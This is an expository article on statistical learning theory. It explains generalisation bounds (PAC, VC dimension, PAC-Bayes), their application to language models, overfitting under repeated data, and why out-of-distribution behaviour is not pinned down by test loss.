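# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the classical generalisation bound

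## What generalisation means: the basic ideas

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained model to do well on data outside its training set. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, the word has a narrower meaning, which is doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. The classical generalisation bound, the field's best-known kind of theorem, covers that case. People who use machine learning often want models to do well on data from other sources too. A hospital might buy a classifier trained on other hospitals' images, or a mathematician might give an unsolved question to a language model whose training problems came from textbooks. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, though they still dispute the term's formal meaning.

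### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input paired with the right answer. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, gives the example of someone new to papayas who wants to predict from the outside whether one will taste good. The input is a short list of features, here colour and softness. The answer, or label, is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. The papayas this person has already eaten, with their labels, form the training set.

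A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For yes-or-no labels, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis class is the set of functions from which the learning algorithm chooses its model. For papayas, it might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two", so choosing a rule means choosing four numbers. A neural network's architecture also defines a hypothesis class, and each setting of the network's parameters, of which there may be billions, determines one function in that class. Training is a search for a setting with low loss on the training set, usually through many small adjustments.

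Low loss on the training set is only a means to doing well on new examples, though. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. Ellie memorises every answer. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and she gets 90% of questions right whether or not she has seen them before. Ellie gets a perfect score if the exam reuses old questions, but her memorised answers don't help with new ones. A test on the training examples, here the past papers, would therefore rank Ellie above Irene, even though Irene would do better on new questions.

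Developers therefore set aside part of their labelled data before training, called the test set, and measure the model's errors on it. They usually set aside another part, the validation set, for choosing between candidate models. Someone who tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect fitted the choice to the test set, and has no unused data left to check how well that model generalises.

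### Distributions and errors

To explain what a score on held-out data estimates, we need the idea of a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible example, input and label together. In the papaya case, it determines how often a soft orange fruit turns up in the island's markets and how often such a fruit is tasty. We observe only samples from the distribution. Its support is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. If the island's papayas range from green to orange, a purple one is outside the support and will never appear in a sample, however large.

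The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption is that all training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Independence and identical distribution can each fail. Ten papayas from a single tree are not independent, because one sweet fruit makes the next more likely to be sweet. Papayas from another island may follow a different distribution, with different colours or a different relationship between colour and taste.

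With a distribution in hand, two kinds of error come apart. In the notation of *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), lightly adapted, a model $h$ with a training set of $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ has training error

$$\hat{\varepsilon}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Its true error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the distribution $D$:

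$$\varepsilon(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

A rule that misjudges 2 of the 40 papayas in its training set has a training error of 5%. Its true error is the share it would misjudge in an endless supply of fruit from the same markets. (Many authors call this quantity the generalisation error.)

Nobody can compute the true error exactly, but a held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate. The model is fixed before it is tested, so estimating its true error only requires estimating an average. With 1,000 fresh papayas and a true error of 10%, the test error will usually be within about two percentage points of the true error. Training error is not an unbiased estimate, because the algorithm picked the model for doing well on the training examples.

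The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, where the true error is measured on the distribution the training examples came from. Suppose the students' exam is multiple choice with four options. Irene gets 10% wrong on both old and new questions, so her gap is zero. Ellie gets nothing wrong on old questions but guesses on new ones and gets about 75% wrong, so her gap is about 75 percentage points. Ellie is an extreme case of overfitting, which means matching the training examples more closely than the distribution behind them. A student can also have a small gap without being competent. A third student who guesses at every question gets about 75% wrong on both old and new ones, so the gap is about zero.

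### Why the data never settle the answer

A perfect fit to the training set does not determine most of a model's predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of addition modulo 5, where one adds two numbers from 0 to 4 and keeps the remainder after division by 5. The training set has three examples: (1, 2) gives 3, (1, 4) gives 0, and (3, 4) gives 2. Someone who has spotted the rule answers 1 for the unseen pair (2, 4). A lookup table that stores the three known answers and fills the other cells at random fits the training set just as well.

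There are 25 possible pairs, and the examples fix the values of three. Each of the other 22 pairs can take any of five values, so $5^{22}$ functions, about 2.4 quadrillion, have zero training error, and exactly one of them is modular addition. If an algorithm arrives at modular addition, something other than the examples must make it favour that function.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Gordon and DesJardins quote a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which a bias is any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term is not pejorative here. A narrow hypothesis class is one source of bias, since it rules out most functions in advance. The training procedure can be another, if it tends to reach some well-fitting functions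 before others.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers usually train it in stages. In pre-training, the network adjusts its parameters to predict missing pieces of an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In most current models the missing piece is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the missing pieces serve as the labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, or pairs of replies with a person's judgement of which is better.

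The vocabulary above still applies, but "the training distribution" becomes hard to specify. Zhao models pre-training data as a weighted mixture of many sources, and observes that the mixture is usually so opaque that it is hard to say which later uses it covers. A question absent from the fine-tuning set may have appeared, with its answer, in the pre-training text.

### Three kinds of new data

In the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, Beery (2024) lists ways in which the data a model is used on can differ from its training data: perturbed inputs, a different mix of labels, longer sequences, different weather, another country, a new measuring instrument. These cases have little in common beyond the mismatch, as three recurring examples will show.

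**A tissue-slide classifier at a new hospital.** To find out whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists examine thin sections of lymph node under a microscope. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes of distribution, one of which consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches from scanned slides of these sections. The input is a patch, and the label is positive if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32-by-32 square as tumour (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021).

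The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, and a different hospital supplies the 85,054 test patches. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) describes the test hospital's staining style as distinctive. All five hospitals use the same pair of dyes, but *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) notes that small differences in the stain and procedure shift the colours. Patients and scanners may differ too. The pathologist's question is the same at every hospital, and a change in the source of the inputs while the task stays the same is called domain shift. Researchers still use the dataset to study it. For example, *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) trains on three of the hospitals and evaluates on the other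 two.

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution it refers to, and that includes the proportion of each class. In this dataset, half of the labelled patches contain tumour, whereas about 95% of the patches in a whole slide are free of it, according to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). A classifier that always answers "no tumour" therefore has an error of 50% on the labelled set but only about 5% on patches as they occur in a slide.

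The 33,560 patches in the same-distribution test come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they differ less from the training data than patches from new patients at a hospital already in the training data would. Beery warns that random splits of correlated data often produce falsely high expectations of how a model will perform.

**Addition with longer numbers.** In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained language model, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. In one experiment, the training numbers have at most 15 digits and the test numbers have up to 20. This tests length generalisation, which means handling inputs longer than any in the training data. The particular lengths are a matter of convenience, and later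 experiments use a wider gap. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested on numbers of 100 digits.

We can write down the distributions here, unlike in the hospital case. To make a training example, Nogueira and colleagues pick a length uniformly between 2 digits and the maximum, then pick two numbers of that length. With a maximum of 15 digits, one training example in fourteen has 15-digit numbers. For their tests, they pick each number uniformly from zero up to the largest allowed, so about 90% of the numbers have the full length. The training and test distributions would therefore differ even if the maximum were the same. Taken literally, the training procedure also never pairs numbers of unequal length, so 52 plus 148, a sample question from their paper, is outside the support of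 the training distribution. That question and a 20-digit sum both have a training probability of exactly zero, though it seems odd to treat them as the same sort of novelty.

**From school problems to research problems.** The remaining example is schematic and isn't based on any single dataset. Developers fine-tune a model on school mathematics questions, such as "which two numbers have sum 10 and product 21?", and then test it on problems that professional mathematicians work on. Solving harder problems than those in the training data is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Harder problems need not be longer to state. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it.

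Difficulty is harder to measure than the number of digits, and a question that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. If nobody knows the right answer to a research problem when the test begins, the examiner has no label to compare with and has to check the argument instead.

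The examples also differ in what the model must do to succeed. In the hospital example, it might only need to ignore colour differences unrelated to cancer. In long addition, it must repeat a familiar procedure, adding digits and carrying, more times than any training example required. A research problem may require an idea that appears in none of the school problems.

Pre-training makes the last two cases even harder to classify. Nogueira and colleagues think it very unlikely that T5's pre-training text contains numbers of 20 or more digits spelled out in English words, so sums in that format are probably new to the model. The school-to-research case is less clear, because web text includes research papers. A problem far beyond anything in the fine-tuning set can still resemble, or even repeat, something in the pre-training data.

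## The classical generalisation bound

A classical generalisation bound gives a number of training examples large enough that low training error implies low true error. The bound holds for whichever model the algorithm picks, requires no test set, and depends on how many functions the algorithm could choose from. The simplest version has a short proof, and later theorems, including those for language models, mostly change one step of it.

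### A finite class, step by step

Suppose a hypothesis class $H$ contains finitely many functions, at least one of which is always right. The learning algorithm sees $m$ examples and returns a function from $H$ that makes no errors on them. We want this function's true error to be at most $\varepsilon$, say 5%. We can't guarantee this for every sample, since the papaya buyer might happen to pick 40 unusual fruit, so we also accept a small probability $\delta$ of failure. Theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$.

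Call a function bad if its true error is greater than $\varepsilon$. The algorithm can go wrong only if some bad function gets every training example right. Take one bad function $h$. It is right on a single random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so its chance of surviving all $m$ examples is

$$\Pr[h \text{ is right on all } m] = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] \le (1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

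This isn't enough yet, because the algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data. A rule with a true error of 10% gets 40 papayas in a row right only about 1.5% of the time, but out of a thousand such rules we should expect about fifteen to manage it. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. $H$ contains at most $|H|$ bad functions, so

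$$\Pr[\text{some bad function survives}] \le |H|\, e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

If we require the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and solve for $m$, we get

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a computer stores a papaya rule's four numbers in 25 bits each, there are at most $2^{100}$ rules, or about $10^{30}$, so $\ln|H|$ is about 69.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, and the required sample is $(69.3 + 4.6)/0.05$, or about 1,480 papayas. The buyer can then be 99% confident that any rule that classifies all of them correctly is wrong about fewer than one new papaya in twenty. The sample is small because it grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class size adds only about 14 papayas.

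### Where the proof uses the i.i.d. assumption

Only the product in the first formula uses the i.i.d. assumption. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities, and identical distribution lets us replace each factor with $1-\varepsilon$, because the training examples come from the same distribution on which we measure the error. The union bound and the algebra after it would hold for any events.

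The exponent can disappear if the examples are not independent. If the buyer's "sample" is 1,480 copies of one papaya, a bad rule that labels that papaya correctly labels the whole sample correctly, and the chance of this may be close to 95%.

If the examples are independent but the test distribution is different, each factor depends on the function's error on the training distribution, which can be zero even for a function that fails completely on the test distribution. For example, a function that adds correctly up to 15 digits and answers 0 to any longer sum fits every training example with at most 15 digits. A slide classifier that is perfect at the three training hospitals and gives the opposite of the right answer at a fourth also fits all its training data. More data from the same source won't rule out either function, so theorems about two different distributions have to assume something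 that links the two.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the four numbers in a papaya rule can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and $\ln|H|$ is useless. But many of these rules give the same labels on a given sample, since moving a limit slightly usually changes no label. We can therefore count the different labellings the class produces on a sample, instead of counting its functions.

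A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class gives that assignment. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

The papaya rules have VC dimension 4. Each rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness, and the fruit inside it count as tasty. If four papayas lie at the points of a diamond, then for any selection of them some rectangle contains exactly that selection. This is impossible with any five papayas. A rectangle that contains the greenest, the most orange, the softest and the hardest also contains the remaining papaya, so no rule can label that one "not tasty" and all the others "tasty".

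By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$ labellings of $n$ inputs. For large $n$, this bound grows like $n^d$ instead of $2^n$. On 1,000 papayas, the rectangles give at most 42 billion of the about $10^{301}$ possible labellings.

Anselm Blumer and three co-authors used this lemma in 1989 to extend the finite bound to infinite classes. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate their theorem. If the class contains a perfect function, there is a constant $C$ such that

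$$m \ge \frac{C \cdot \mathrm{VCdim}(H)}{\varepsilon} \log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

independent examples from a distribution are enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every function with zero training error to have true error at most $\varepsilon$ on the same distribution. The standard proof imagines a second sample of $m$ examples. A bad function that survives the first sample would probably make many errors on the second, so only the labellings of these $2m$ inputs matter, and Sauer's lemma limits their number. The argument swaps examples between the two samples and relies on this making no difference to the probabilities. That holds because all the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

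### When no function is perfect

Two papayas with the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case no rule based on those features is always right. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the class contains a perfect function. The proof then needs Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. For one fixed function, it limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ to $e^{-2mt^2}$. A union bound over the class, solved for $t$, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

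$$\varepsilon(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Because of the square root, this version requires more data. For the same $2^{100}$ rules and the same $\delta$, keeping the gap below 0.05 takes about 14,800 papayas, ten times as many as before. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, while halving $\varepsilon$ in the earlier bound takes only twice as much. This is because one mistake is enough to rule out a function that is supposed to be perfect, whereas telling a true error of 35% from one of 30% requires averaging out sampling noise, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. For infinite classes, the VC dimension again replaces $\ln|H|$, up to constants and logarithms.

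### Why the bound fails for deep networks

A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters is specified by 32 million bits, so its class may contain as many as $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, even the less demanding bound, which assumes the class contains a perfect function, requires about 440 million examples.

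Few labelled datasets are that large. The tissue-slide dataset has 302,436 training patches, for which the same formula limits the network's true error to about 7,300%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits any error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that VC-dimension bounds are often vacuous for neural networks, as are many bounds that apply more recent theory to a network's weights. A vacuous bound isn't evidence that a network generalises badly, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and a network may do well with far fewer.

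An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave strong reason to doubt that a cleverer count of the functions would rescue the classical approach. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained standard image classifiers on real data and, separately, on a copy with random labels in place of the true ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", they used a small version of the Inception network, AlexNet and plain multilayer networks. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they used a full Inception network.

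Training proceeded much as usual with random labels, even though a photograph contains no information about a random label, and networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10. Hardt and Recht (2021) report in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that test error with fully random labels was 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. When the experimenters randomised only a fraction of the labels, test error rose smoothly with that fraction.

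Learning the random labels is a valid problem with a fixed distribution, and its generalisation gap is 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must hold for this problem too, so it must be at least about 90 points. It is just as large for the real labels, because the class and the number of examples are the same. To be useful for these networks, a bound must also depend on something else, such as which function training found.

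### Charging for the description of one function

PAC-Bayes bounds do this by changing the union step. The classical proof divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among all functions. We can instead choose weights $P(h)$ that sum to at most 1 and give each function a share $\delta P(h)$. The same use of Hoeffding's inequality then leads to

$$\varepsilon(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

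The weights are known as the prior, and the proof requires us to fix them before seeing the data. If every function gets the weight $1/|H|$, we are back at the agnostic bound. With unequal weights, the bound is tighter for functions we favoured in advance. (The general PAC-Bayes theorem covers models that pick a function at random each time, and it measures how far that random choice departs from the prior.)

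A popular prior favours functions with short descriptions. Suppose a code describes each function $h$ in $L(h)$ bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. Let $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$. These weights sum to at most 1, and the penalty term $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $L(h)\ln 2$. The penalty therefore depends on the length of the compressed model instead of the number of functions the architecture could represent. A network of a million parameters that compresses to 100 bits has the same penalty as a simple rule that takes 100 bits to describe.

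This bound is uninformative in the random-label experiment, as it should be. Describing a network that has memorised $n$ random labels from ten classes takes at least about $n\log_2 10$ bits, because anyone with the images could recover the labels from the network. The bound on the gap is then at least $\sqrt{(\ln 10)/2}$, or 107%, for any $n$. A network trained on real labels might have a much shorter description, in which case the bound can be informative.

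Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks in 2017. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues based a bound on code length in 2019 and how others tightened it, mainly by training networks with fewer trainable parameters and storing them at lower precision. These bounds apply to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

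### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters than those image classifiers, but also far more data. If a model has a billion 16-bit parameters and is trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, which we idealise as independent, then $\ln|H|$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$. The agnostic bound then limits the gap in next-token error to about two percentage points, without any need to compress the model.

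Tokens are not independent, however. The words before a token help to predict it, and a document that mentions papayas once will probably mention them again. A thousand tokens from one article therefore provide less evidence about language in general than a thousand tokens from different articles. If we treat whole documents as the independent units and suppose that each has 1,000 tokens, then $m$ falls to $10^{10}$ and the permitted gap rises to about 0.74.

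In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) accepted that drawback and computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, using documents as the examples. A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality needs one, so they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing to keep every token's probability from getting close to zero.

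To get short descriptions, they trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers. Their best bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, while uniform guessing over the vocabulary gives 15.62. The bound on the error rate for predicting the next token was 96.4%. Ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of only 4.35 bits on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous. The compressed model had a held-out loss of 10.53 bits and often produced ungrammatical text, so the result showed that a guarantee was possible, but for a model too poor to be useful.

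Individual tokens can count as examples again if the bound is on a different quantity. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every context from the training text and bounds the model's expected loss if only the next token were drawn afresh. After "the papaya was", for example, the text might have continued with "ripe" instead of "sweet". Given the context, the difference between the actual loss and its expected value averages zero. A version of Hoeffding's inequality from the theory of martingales applies to sequences of such differences without requiring independence, so the number of examples is the number of tokens.

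With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the penalty is small enough that the bound beats guessing for models that people use. For LLaMA2-7B, stored at 2 bits per parameter, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing, and a bound of 47.5% on the next-token error. The 70-billion-parameter version had looser bounds of 6.39 bits per token and 58.3% because its description is longer.

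They also checked whether common word pairs alone could explain such a bound. On their GPT-2 data, a simple table of which token follows which gets a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. Longer tables do worse because they take so much space to describe. But the guarantee holds only for contexts that occur in the text used to compute it. A new article consists almost entirely of new contexts, and so does a sum with more digits than any in that text. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, the expected loss on the old contexts did correlate at 98% with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but a correlation among a few related models doesn't prove that the guarantee extends to new contexts.

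Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. The main penalty in the earlier bound grows with $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. In their bound it grows with $\mathcal{C}$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ when $\mathcal{C}$ is well below 1. They considered models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

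For a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate a permitted gap of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats, the most the bound permits, to choosing among about 45. The bound therefore excludes most of the range between good prediction and guessing, but the gap it permits is far larger than the tiny gaps researchers observe in practice.

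Most of the remaining slack comes from the description length. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to describe a model without listing its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects the ones the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can repeat the training and get the same student. The list is short when the two models largely agree, however many parameters they have.

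With this code, Qiu and colleagues certify a gap of 0.26 nats for a model of 247 million parameters that predicts single characters, where guessing gives a loss of about 4.6 nats. This gap isn't directly comparable with the 1.8 nats above, since a token usually covers several characters. For models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary tokens, their bounds beat those from 4-bit storage, even assuming that such storage does no harm. The bounds also tighten as models and data grow together. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass. The penalty then grew, which correctly predicted overfitting.

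These guarantees apply to the student, not to the teacher. The researchers calculate the length of the code without producing it, because the encoding could take exponentially long. The guarantees also still bound the next-token loss in contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues point out that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more, and Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even models with the same minimal test loss can behave differently on unfamiliar prompts.

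### Tighter bounds for fine-tuning

The tightest guarantees are for fine-tuning, because only the change to the pre-trained model has to be described. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program rewards answers that pass a check, such as matching the known solution. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they treat the random numbers behind each attempt as part of the example. They first train a model in the usual way, then transfer what it learned to a copy whose changes take very few bits to describe.

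The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy, and always above that of the model before fine-tuning. For a model trained on school mathematics, this would be a strong guarantee about new school problems from the same source, but it would not cover research problems, which come from a different distribution.

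Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models to judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. In their most extreme setting, describing the change to a model with 8 billion parameters takes 80 bits, plus some small overheads. For a description of that length, the square-root formula limits the gap to about one percentage point on a benchmark with 300,567 labelled examples. The certified error rates on that benchmark were between 16.9% and 22.6%, so most of the certified error is error the judges actually make. Ordinary fine-tuning gave test errors 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but its descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits and every bound was vacuous. With heavy compression, even 792 examples were enough for a non-vacuous bound.

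Both results require the prior to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. This is hard to check because the prior includes the pre-trained model. If some of those examples were in the pre-training data, the model may already have memorised their answers, and the theorem no longer applies.

The i.i.d. assumption also remains. Lamb and colleagues require the prompts and the model under supervision, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), to stay the same between certification and use. A company that rewrites those instructions changes the distribution and needs to compute a new certificate from new examples.

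## Why attention moved beyond the same-distribution test

The classical bound covers only new examples from the training distribution, and researchers knew this long before language models existed. Aaronson and colleagues trace domain adaptation theory, which bounds a model's error on one distribution after training on another, to a 2006 paper by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. David Hume raised the underlying puzzle in the eighteenth century, when he asked why past sunrises give us any reason to expect another one.

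The emphasis changed with language models. Reizinger and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that good performance on held-out text no longer explains the most interesting things these models do. The case for looking beyond held-out performance rests on three claims: large language models do nearly as well on held-out text as on training text, models with equal loss on held-out text can behave differently on other inputs, and people use the models on inputs the training data barely cover.

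### The saturation regime

After the random-label experiments of 2016, many theorists studied the interpolation regime, in which a network has enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly in many different ways. They asked why the fit that training produces also works on held-out data. Reizinger and colleagues propose that language models have moved to a "saturation regime", in which the model has also reached the lowest possible test loss. Many different models may share that loss, so the question becomes which of them training produces.

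The term "saturated" comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), which defines a saturated model as one whose predicted probabilities exactly equal the true ones. Such a model's loss isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The paper adds that this point was computationally hard to reach on real, large-scale data.

A small gap between training and test loss is a much weaker condition than saturation, and it is expected when a model trains on each document only once. Each document is still new to the model when its loss is computed, so that loss is a fair estimate of the true loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) says that training runs that make the best use of a fixed computing budget typically make at most one pass over the corpus.

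Whether the loss is also close to its minimum is a separate matter. Researchers often summarise language-model training with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms shrink as models and datasets grow but never reach zero, so under this law no finite model is saturated in the strict sense. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that experimenters use the word loosely, for test losses that are close to the best.

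This looseness barely affects the claim that models with equal loss can behave differently. If anything, more models share a loss slightly above the minimum than share the minimum itself. But it weakens the suggestion that we can learn nothing more from the test loss, because a model whose loss can still fall may also improve on other inputs as it falls.

### Repeated data and overfitting

The argument for a small gap assumed that each document is new to the model, which may not remain true. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. Developers who run short of text can make several passes over it, called epochs, but by the second epoch the model has already seen every document.

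Kim and colleagues simulated this shortage by limiting models to 200 million tokens. The held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the first several epochs and then rose. Larger models did not solve the problem. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found the same pattern with 10 to 100 million tokens. Held-out loss fell for roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose while training loss kept falling, which is ordinary overfitting.

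How soon it begins depends on the amount of distinct text per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, closely followed

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. Take a model with 300 million parameters. Four epochs over 6 billion tokens give $z = 0.15$ and a cost of about 0.003 bits per byte, which is negligible. Eight epochs over 300 million tokens give $z = 7$ and a cost of about 0.16.

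The second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Later epochs were worth less, and heavy repetition could do net harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

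Overfitting has partial remedies. Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every step, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and that with this change held-out loss fell steadily as model size increased. Lovelace and colleagues report that ten times the usual amount cuts their measure of overfitting by about 70%. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also helps. Yang and colleagues found that four models together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of twice the width, using the same computation.

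So the objection holds for small corpora and heavy repetition, but a couple of epochs over a large corpus change little. All these experiments used models of about two billion parameters or fewer, so any estimate of overfitting in the largest models is an extrapolation. If overfitting becomes serious, the same-distribution test will matter more again because developers will need it to decide when to stop training, though it still won't distinguish between two models that pass it equally well.

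### Equal loss, different behaviour

To show that such models exist, Reizinger and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of a's followed by equally many b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, up to 256 symbols. Two rules together define these strings:

- the numbers of a's and b's are equal;
- an a never follows a b.

A prompt such as aaab obeys both rules so far, and adding bb completes it correctly. The prompt abaa has already broken the rule about order, so no continuation can turn it into a string of the training kind. The model can still obey the rule about numbers by adding bb, which gives abaabb, with three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues use the term rule extrapolation for keeping one rule when the prompt makes the other impossible to keep.

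The test used all 256 eight-letter prompts made of a and b. Only five of them, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can begin a training string. The other 251 have zero probability under the training distribution, so they are outside its support.

To see why the test loss places no limits on these prompts, write $p$ for the true distribution over strings and $q$ for the model's. The model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

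$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A string with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, so a model can match $p$ perfectly on every string that occurs and still behave in any way after abaa. Its behaviour there is not statistically identifiable, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the data distribution would not determine it.

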